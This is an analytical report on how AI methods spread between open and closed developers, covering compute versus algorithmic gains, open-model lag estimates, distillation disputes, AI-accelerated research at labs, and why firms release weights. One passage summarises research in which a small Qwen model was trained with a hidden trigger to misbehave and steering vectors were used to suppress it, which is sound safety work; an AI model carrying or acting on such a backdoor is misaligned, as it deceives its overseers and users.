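| Developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, enough to explain the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences there to compute. This comparison relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, but compute remained the main factor when they excluded all such estimates.

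Small models improved for different reasons. Minitron matched Flan-UL2 with one fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and Nvidia's own technique contributed about equally to this reduction. Including smaller developers raises the reduction from 50-fold to nearly 8,000-fold. Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even among models from the same major developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

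Some of this efficiency comes from other people's compute. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's technique. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text, and Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into the smaller version. The regression counts only the compute used to train the small model, so both companies look more efficient than they were.

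The remainder, which accounts for 47% of the variation among all 809 models, may include some of the progress made with open weights. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied most of the data, and 770 of its entries came from 211 base models. The regression often assigned a fine-tuned model the same compute as its base model, which put any improvement from fine-tuning into the remainder. The remainder also contains luck, specialisation and training aimed at the test, so nobody can say how much of it reflects better methods.

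### Which methods a small group can find

These studies conflict less than they appear to, because finding a method, benefiting from it and getting the best benchmark scores take very different amounts of compute. The Transformer is the best example. Its inventors needed only eight chips, and the MIT group detected its steeper scaling curve in three days on eight chips of a later, now outdated type. But only developers with far more compute could obtain a 352-fold gain from it.

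DeepMind's experiments to find Chinchilla's rule took about 2,600 times as much compute as the ones that introduced the Transformer. A small group would have had little reason to doubt the older rule, because it works about as well at 10²⁰ operations. Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is at larger scales. This may have happened with Muon, whose advantage seems to shrink as models grow.

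People with few chips can therefore find many useful methods but often cannot tell which ones will matter at scale. Technical reports from large developers partly make up for this. When Meta or DeepSeek describes which published ideas it used in a full-sized model, everyone else learns that those ideas worked at that scale. Developers write less about the ideas that failed.

Released weights also change who benefits from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues see an advantage for developers with the most compute, but it applies to training models from scratch. Someone who downloads Llama 3 gets the Transformer's large-scale gain without paying for the training run. According to Mertens and colleagues' figures, better methods have mattered most for models well below the frontier, which are also the easiest to run and alter on people's own machines.

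### The missing measurements of post-training

Gundlach's and Barnett's studies leave out post-training, the stage where people use open weights most. The standard early estimate of post-training gains comes from a 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, which expressed each technique's gain as the multiple of training compute that would improve performance equally. Most of the techniques they studied had gains above 5 on the tasks they were designed for, and many had gains above 20. Toolformer's gain was more than 20, because it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Its fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as its pretraining. Training a small model on a larger one's explanations had a gain of about 10 and used 2.5% as much compute as pretraining.

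Davidson and colleagues did not know how these gains change with scale or how well they combine. Pretraining gains combined poorly in the MIT ablations, so multiplying these gains could overstate their total effect.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, August 2025) estimates how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. The estimate uses a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute, fitted to OpenAI's ordinary models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much. The central estimate across several benchmarks and models was about 10 times, while reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

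This estimate is rough. Developers had not confirmed which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and the results for Anthropic's Claude ranged from 1 to 100. About half of Claude's gain came from longer reasoning at answer time, which made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. Ho and Berg could not repeat the calculation for Qwen or DeepSeek because too few of those models had the necessary data. Their figures therefore describe closed models, although most of the open research on reasoning used Qwen. They also do not give a yearly rate. The only yearly rate for post-training in Epoch AI's later survey is an informal figure of 3 from Anthropic, given without supporting reasoning.

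Reinforcement learning may also need large-scale compute to produce a base model strong enough to earn some rewards. Forethought expects the benefit to grow with the compute used to train the model, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Replications of R1 also suggest that the choice of base model matters. Qwen2.5 7B ended up scoring far higher than Llama 3.1 8B, although some of the difference probably comes from old test questions in Qwen's training data.

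## How ideas pass between open and closed developers

Open-weight models usually reach a given benchmark score a few months after closed ones. This lag shows how long closed developers keep a lead, but not where open developers got their methods. They may have found the same methods independently, read about them, hired people who knew them, or trained on closed models' answers. Closed developers can also read everything that open ones publish.

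### How far open models trail closed ones

One way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to count back from an open model's release to the date when a closed model first scored as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method to estimate that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it matched GPT-5.4's score. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Open developers would not necessarily reach 60 in another 3.4 months.

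The estimates below use different tests. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also gives separate lags for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Mozilla used data on the length of task each model can handle, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's autumn report used a composite leaderboard called AI World. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives an estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute.

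| Estimate | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 (Semafor) | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Hugging Face, autumn 2026 (凤凰网) | Composite leaderboard | 2–5 |

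Estimates of how far any single open model lags behind closed ones are rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). That puts Kimi K2.6 at least five months behind, but the margin of error on its score runs from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap between open and closed models.

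Mozilla's figure comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. In Mozilla's fit, the horizons of closed models double every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means closed models handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models do. When a closed model can manage 12-hour tasks, an open one can manage about 7-hour tasks. Open models' horizons double every 3.9 months in the same fit, and if both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap on its own index had widened slightly since October 2025. Either trend could reverse with a few new releases.

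All these estimates compare released models. A closed developer may use a model internally for months before selling access to it, so its real lead may be longer.

Either independent discovery or copying could explain a short lag. Developers read the same papers and use similar chips, so rivals may solve the same problem at about the same time, as Meta and kaiokendev did with position interpolation. Copying can also be quick because post-training is short. Together AI, for example, trained its programming agent in six days. The lag in hacking may be longer because open developers learned from closed models' answers and those models refused many hacking requests, or because open developers put less work into hacking.

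### From closed models to open ones

A closed developer's results can show open developers that an approach works. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it did not publish the algorithm and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek had already published GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by then. It released R1 four months after o1, and Epoch AI described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI's result probably gave other developers a reason to use more compute on long reasoning. Outsiders cannot tell how much o1 influenced R1 without knowing when DeepSeek started work on it.

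Distillation gives developers training data from a closed model, as well as the knowledge that something is possible. A developer sends prompts to the closed model, records its answers and trains its own model on them, as the Stanford group did for Alpaca. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate and common method that leading developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

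In that statement, from February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it also accused Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. By September it had described five campaigns totalling nearly 200 million exchanges, and Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a joint advisory of 8 September from the National Security Agency and other US agencies. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

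In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation against Alibaba for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' claims groundless and accused the United States of a double standard, since American companies distil models too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Criticism also came from outside the Chinese government. In July, after US officials had accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property for Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s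 Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers in several places saw no evidence of distillation, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the accused companies gained. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, 151 million exchanges would total 151 billion tokens, about 1% of the text Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. For post-training, however, that could be an enormous dataset, with 2,900 times as many exchanges as there were examples used to train Alpaca. But companies also use Claude for ordinary work. According to Begeek, a campaign that Anthropic linked to Moonshot used Claude to analyse surveillance footage. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed data and comparing the results.

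In smaller distillation experiments, imitating ChatGPT taught LLaMA mostly style, but training on recorded runs from closed models nearly tripled a Qwen model's score on programming tasks. Together AI then did better without runs from closed models. Distillation therefore seems to be a fast way to acquire particular skills, but not the only way.

Distillation also transfers a model's performance but not the methods used to train it. A company that trains on Claude's answers can catch up without learning how Anthropic trained Claude or how to go further. Its training then looks more efficient than its own methods would make it. Moonshot could hardly have learned from Claude's answers how to stabilise Muon in a model with a trillion parameters. A company can do original research while distilling a rival's model, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other.

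### From open work to closed models

Closed developers have adopted outside methods too. OpenAI added DPO, a method from Stanford, to its fine-tuning service and made SWE-bench Verified from a benchmark that began at Princeton.

The clearest case is YaRN, the method for extending context windows that grew out of Reddit posts by hobbyists working with a leaked model. OpenAI, a leading closed laboratory, used it in gpt-oss, whose weights it released in 2025. The model's configuration file specifies YaRN with a factor of 32, which extends the window from 4,096 tokens to 131,072, and uses Peng and colleagues' thresholds of 1 and 32. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's closed models use YaRN, since gpt-oss may have a different design.

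Outsiders know that gpt-oss uses YaRN only because OpenAI released the model. They can't inspect the weights of a closed model, and its developer doesn't have to list the papers its staff read. Even if a former employee described a method, outsiders often couldn't tell whether the company had borrowed it or found it independently. Borrowing by open developers is much easier to see. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, cite each other in their reports. A count of documented cases would therefore make ideas seem to flow mostly among open developers, or from closed to open, whatever the true balance was.

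### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google employee argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage over open developers. The memo was one employee's opinion, not the company's position. It appeared about two months after the LLaMA leak and drew on the work that followed, including Vicuna and the spread of LoRA. The employee argued that many quick experiments on small models would outpace slow work on giant ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. The employee advised Google to learn from outsiders and publish the weights of some small models. The employee's complaint that people inside Google made too little use of LoRA is further evidence that useful outside methods do not spread automatically.

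Some of the memo's evidence was weak. It cited Vicuna's 92% score, which came from the kind of test that Gudibande and colleagues criticised later that month.

The memo's prediction that the gap would narrow has held up better. According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of benchmarks, at 60% of the price. But the memo was mostly wrong about who would narrow the gap. Well-funded companies with very large models did so, rather than hobbyists with small ones. Cheap experiments alone were also unlikely to narrow it, given the importance of compute at the frontier, which Mertens and colleagues measured.

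Customers still use closed models, too. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Closed models also kept a clear lead in some kinds of work. On a test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3, so it would be expected to win about 63% of direct comparisons.

### A proposal for small analogue models

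Closed developers that will not release their best models could release small ones that resemble them. *Position*, by researchers at the company Martian, proposes requiring this. One to three months after releasing a leading model, a developer would have to publish an "analog model" with 0.5–5% as many parameters, a similar architecture and the same training data. The developer would also distil the large model into the small one. It would release the weights under a permissive licence, with scripts or equivalent documentation but only a general description of the data.

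*Position* estimates the cost at $92,759 for a model with 8 billion parameters, including $70,053 for 5,700 chip-hours of pretraining. That is far too low if the data must be the same. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so 8 billion parameters and Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would need about 7.4 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would take about 520,000 hours, about 90 times the estimate. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $1 million, which a leading company could still easily afford.

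The proposal works only if findings from the small model apply to the large one. The main evidence comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to misbehave whenever it saw a trigger. They found a vector that stopped this and translated it for two larger models with the same flaw, one with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. The trigger then worked less than 5% of the time, down from nearly 100%. In another experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion.

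These results are encouraging, but the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a closed model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analogue. Translating a vector also requires access to the internals of both models, so outsiders could discover a vector but only the developer could test it on the large model. *Position* also cites an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4 learned from a much weaker model's labels, and states that this recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance. In its own summary, OpenAI described a more modest result, close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks.

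None of this evidence is about better ways to train models, where small experiments can mislead because the benefits of some methods change greatly with scale. An analogue would probably contribute to algorithmic progress mainly by giving researchers information. The required scripts and the model's design would reveal choices that closed developers now keep secret, though the proposal would let them withhold their optimisers and training infrastructure. Developers might resist the proposal because of this disclosure, which is also what would make it useful to researchers.

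### Research by closed laboratories' own models

Closed developers also use their own models to do research, sometimes before outsiders can use them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much this speeds up AI development and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. It reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

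METR made a more direct assessment between August and October 2026. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

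| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the added speed, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration on three of four measures to reasoning models, so a new training method can change the pace without AI doing the research. METR also found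 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement.

Readers cannot check the central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress. METR took no payment but depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

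The redactions mattered because Anthropic's public and private statements had already differed. In August, the company told the public that AI had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called a doubling plausible, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July.

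Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own work, Decrypt reported in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This is a reason to doubt attempts to infer the pace of research from the amount of code, including Kwa's. But in late November, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as saying that the use of AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two companies may measure progress differently, or AI may help one more than the other.

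If closed laboratories are speeding up, the gap in progress can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. At twice the old pace, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did before. Outsiders would also have less chance to learn the methods behind the speedup, since Anthropic's reason for the redactions implies that other developers do not yet know some of them. In that case, shared artefacts would account for a smaller part of progress at the frontier.

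Openly shared ideas could be an important input to automated research. Prime Intellect's agents could not beat the speedrun baseline without methods that people had posted publicly. Agents inside a closed laboratory can search the same public papers and code, and outsiders would find it hard to see what they borrowed. Published research also still relies mainly on open models. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one.

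## Why firms release weights and when they stop

Most models that researchers download come from companies that could have kept them closed. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk. Economists have tried to explain why other companies give their models away, and their theories also predict when a company will stop.

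### Faster improvement or revenue from access

Habibi, whose study also estimated LLaMA's effect on research activity, treats release as a choice between improving a model faster and earning money from it now. Suppose a company owns a language model that is better than the best open one. It also owns some of the applications that could use the model, and other companies own the rest. Every application earns more with a better model. In each period, the company has two options:

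- **Release the weights.** Other companies use the model for free, and their work improves it. The company earns money only from its own applications, and it can't take the weights back.
- **Keep the model closed for now.** The company sells access, but only its own work improves the model. Companies that don't buy access use the open alternative and improve that instead. The company can still release its model later.

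In Habibi's baseline, each unit of compute a company uses to adapt the model adds half a unit of quality. If the owner uses 10 units and outsiders use 30, a released model improves by 20 and a closed one by 5. The owner picks the option with the higher sum of present and discounted future profits.

The company's lead matters because customers pay only for what they can't get free. With no lead, the company can't make money by keeping its model closed, so it may as well release the model and benefit from outsiders' work on it. As the lead grows, customers will pay more for access, and beyond some point this revenue is worth more than outside help.

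Whether a company releases its weights also depends on its share of the applications. A company with few applications gains little from a better model and would rather sell access. One with a moderate share has enough applications to benefit, while outsiders still do much of the work of improving the model. A company that owns nearly all the applications does most of that work itself, so release adds little, but it would also have few customers for a closed model, so this reasoning alone doesn't settle what it would do. Habibi solved the equations by computer and found that companies with a moderate share would release models with the largest leads. The parameter values were illustrative, so only the general pattern is meaningful.

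Patents suggest that even very large companies work in only a moderate share of the technical areas involved in text generation. Microsoft's patent applications on text generation covered 12% of the technical categories that appear in such patents, and IBM's covered 25%.

The model also implies that a closed developer should charge less than the price that maximises its immediate revenue, because customers it loses will improve the open alternative. In the model, a developer with a small lead benefits from a strong open community, while one with a large lead would gain from weakening it, for example by lobbying for restrictions.

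### Evidence from 86 models

To test the prediction about leads, Habibi compared 86 models with scores on the MMLU exam. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model at the time, its chance of release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than other developers to release a model. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release one than other for-profit developers with similar models.

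This correlation could have other causes. A company that plans to sell access has more reason to spend heavily on quality, so the decision to stay closed may cause the lead. A developer may also withhold its strongest models because it considers them dangerous. Many models had no MMLU score, and Habibi notes that better models were probably more likely to have one. The 86 models also came from far fewer developers, so a few companies' policies could account for much of the pattern.

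The regression doesn't test the prediction about middling reach, since it only separates three large companies from the rest. The three may have released more models because they had many applications, or because they could afford to forgo the revenue.

### Learning from other developers and helping rivals

*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) rates the openness of 95 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI on six features, including the licence, the training data and how easily others could fine-tune the model. In the paper's theory, when a company releases a model openly, other developers produce fine-tuning recipes, bug reports and data that the company can use in its next model, but rivals can also learn from the release.

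The researchers compared 62 models with their successors. For every 100 additional developers who built on a model, the next one scored about 0.05 higher on a quality scale from 0 to 1. That is large relative to the median score of 0.17, but the estimate is only weakly significant. A company that attracts many developers may be improving its models quickly for other reasons.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. Of the four main developers, only Alibaba had a clear short-term benefit. They infer that companies expected long-term rewards from better future models.

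However, the researchers inferred the long-term rewards instead of observing them. They assumed that companies choose the most profitable degree of openness, so they treated any openness that short-term benefits don't explain as evidence of long-term value. This would include weights released to build a reputation or because a company's leaders believed in openness. The estimates are also unstable. The researchers assumed a short-term return of 2.5 per adopter in the first step but estimated 0.03 in the second, and they could not get the two to agree by repeating the steps. The study leaves out closed models, so it can't show why a company would withhold a model's weights.

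Closed developers also learn from users, which weakens the theory that firms release weights for that purpose. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, points out that closed developers see users' conversations and feedback, while developers of open models generally don't. Someone who downloads a model may improve it without telling its owner.

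Openness may also attract fewer developers as models get better. In Jamison and Yu's estimates, a 0.1 increase in the openness score was associated with about 48% more adoption for a model of median quality but about 19% less for the best model in the sample. They suggest that the best models are too large for most people to run themselves, so being free to do so matters less. If this is right, companies have less reason to open their strongest models even when they can't make much money from selling access.

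### Collective invention

Companies shared inventions with competitors long before software existed. In 1983, the economist Robert Allen used the term "collective invention" to describe how nineteenth-century ironmakers in Cleveland, a district in the north of England, freely told one another about changes to their blast furnaces. The furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80 feet tall, and the air blown into them became much hotter, which saved fuel. Building a furnace was an expensive experiment, and engineers couldn't predict the best design from theory. Each firm shared the results of its few experiments and received everyone else's.

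Training a large language model is a similar kind of experiment. Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's architecture and DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's version of Muon, an exchange that looks much like Allen's case. The theory explains why a company would publish a technical report, but it explains the release of weights less well. A furnace owner who shared a design still sold the iron, whereas a company that releases weights also gives away the product, and other firms can then sell access to it.

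Habibi also points out that the firms in the historical cases were usually small and had little money for research, whereas very large companies have released many of the important language models. Collective invention may therefore describe the Chinese start-ups better than Meta.

### Meta's changes of policy

Meta is the best test of these theories because it has changed its policy several times. Its early releases fit Habibi's account well. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would build generative AI into all its products and didn't expect much revenue from LLaMA in the near term. In 2024, Meta wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", a statement that Jamison and Yu quote. Since then, it has become slower to release weights and has begun to sell access.

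| Model | Announced | What Meta offered outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Weights on the same day |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 | No weights |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Use through Meta's website and app |
| Muse Glimmer, a smaller model distilled from Muse Spark | August 2026 | A promise of weights under an open-source licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Paid access |
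| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Weights, with limits on commercial use |

Meta's decision in April to keep Muse Spark closed fits the theory less well. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) acknowledges weaknesses in programming and long agent tasks, so Meta's lead may not have been large. Keeping the model closed also earned Meta little revenue from access, since it offered the API only to selected users. Fortune (2026) described this as more restrictive than its rivals' paid models.

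Meta may have wanted to protect its methods instead. By its own measurements, its new pretraining recipe matched the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, a compute-equivalent gain of more than 10. Meta attributed this algorithmic progress to better architecture, optimisation and data selection but didn't explain the changes in enough detail for others to copy them.

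The releases in October fit Habibi's theory much better. AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Meta called Muse Wonder its most capable model yet. *Meta发布Muse Wonder模型* (杨, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Muse Wonder beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on some benchmarks and that Meta no longer put open models first. Meta was now selling access to Muse Wonder, its best model, and three days after launching it released the weights of the older model, which earned less.

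Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many developers can use it commercially without paying. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) adds that Meta provided tools for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so outsiders can use the model for post-training research. Meta released the weights of this updated version 190 days after the original Muse Spark appeared. It also gave the open version extra safety training, so caution may explain some of the delay.

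### OpenAI, the Chinese laboratories and Nvidia

Habibi's model assumes each company has only one language model. In practice, a company can sell its best model and release a weaker one without losing much revenue. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, and Google does it with Gemma, which it distils from its closed Gemini models. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed in 2020 also fits the theory, because GPT-3 was far ahead of any open model.

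The Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot release their weights, although Habibi's model predicts that companies with so few applications would keep them and sell access. One possible reason is that they have trailed the closed leaders, and foreign customers would have had little reason to pay an unfamiliar company for a slightly worse closed model. Public money may be another reason, since RedMonk reports that China supports developers of open models through funds such as an $8 billion national AI investment fund. Alibaba has a more ordinary motive, because its models bring customers to its cloud-computing business.

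These reasons may weaken as the companies need more revenue. RedMonk suggests that uncertain finances may explain some of the recent moves to stricter terms, such as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first increase in the list price of an open model. According to RedMonk, Chinese companies still typically release weights within 10 to 14 days of announcing a model, while American companies often take 100 days or more.

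A company can also release weights under a licence that limits competition. But courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights, so it is unclear how enforceable such licences are.

Nvidia has a different motive, because it earns money when people run models on its chips, whoever made them. A better open model can increase demand for chips, and the profits can pay for Nvidia's own Nemotron models. Nvidia therefore has less reason to close a model with a large lead than a company that sells access does. This fits the history of PyTorch, where chipmakers accounted for the increase in outside contributions after Meta gave up control. However, a method that greatly reduced the need for chips could be less welcome to Nvidia, because it could hurt sales.

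### Public and non-profit supply

Because companies can stop releasing weights, some researchers want public bodies or non-profits to supply open models. These suppliers don't need revenue from access, so a growing lead gives them no reason to stop. They are also more willing to publish data and training code, which allow experiments that weights alone don't. The Allen Institute already makes the Olmo models, and Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

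Both produce much smaller models than the leading companies do. The researcher Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in 2025 to campaign for closing this gap. It calls for an American laboratory with at least 10,000 leading chips for training open models, about ten times as many as the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million a year.

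The main objection is that public budgets can't keep up with company spending. NTIA compares the $2.6 billion over six years requested in 2023 for a shared American research facility with the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on chips in 2024 alone. Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

The cost of a single training run is a weaker objection. Kimi K2 used about 33 billion parameters for each of 15.5 trillion training tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, that would take about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost roughly $4.3 million. The Allen Institute's cluster could finish the run in about three months. Mixture-of-experts models such as K2 usually run below 40%, and the estimate leaves out staff, failed experiments and post-training. Keeping up is much harder than catching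 up once because those costs recur with every new model.

Another objection follows from Habibi's model, in which improvements cost more to develop as the existing open models get better, until only large companies find them worthwhile. A public laboratory that tried to beat Kimi K3 could spend a lot and add little. It would probably contribute more by publishing complete recipes and data for somewhat smaller models, which companies rarely do, and by keeping enough skilled staff to train larger ones if companies stopped releasing theirs. Relying on public laboratories is also risky, because a government can cut their budgets.

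### Chip controls and the proposed ban on Chinese models

The US government influences the supply of open models by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions could reduce supply, because Chinese developers need compute to train strong base models. But they could also encourage release, because a company that lacks the chips to serve many customers loses less revenue by giving its weights away, and sharing methods saves developers from repeating each other's experiments. Chinese developers engaged more with open projects after the controls, though the controls may not be the only reason.

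In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US Treasury Secretary and the White House science adviser raised the idea of banning American companies from using Chinese models. RedMonk reports that a group representing start-ups objected within two days, and that two days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia published a letter against restrictions on open models, whose signatories included Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed the next day, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week. Mozilla reported that by September Washington had decided against a ban.

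The letter is weak evidence against Habibi's prediction that leading closed developers would want to restrict open rivals. OpenAI and Google signed it despite having strong closed models, but Anthropic did not sign. However, OpenAI and Google also release open models, and signing a popular letter requires little sacrifice.

A ban could have reduced future releases, though it would not have removed weights people had already downloaded. Chinese companies publish partly to get contributions from American developers, which they would have lost. American companies might also have become less willing to release weights. Without Chinese competition, their lead over the best open model their customers could legally use would have grown, and in Habibi's model a larger lead makes staying closed more profitable.
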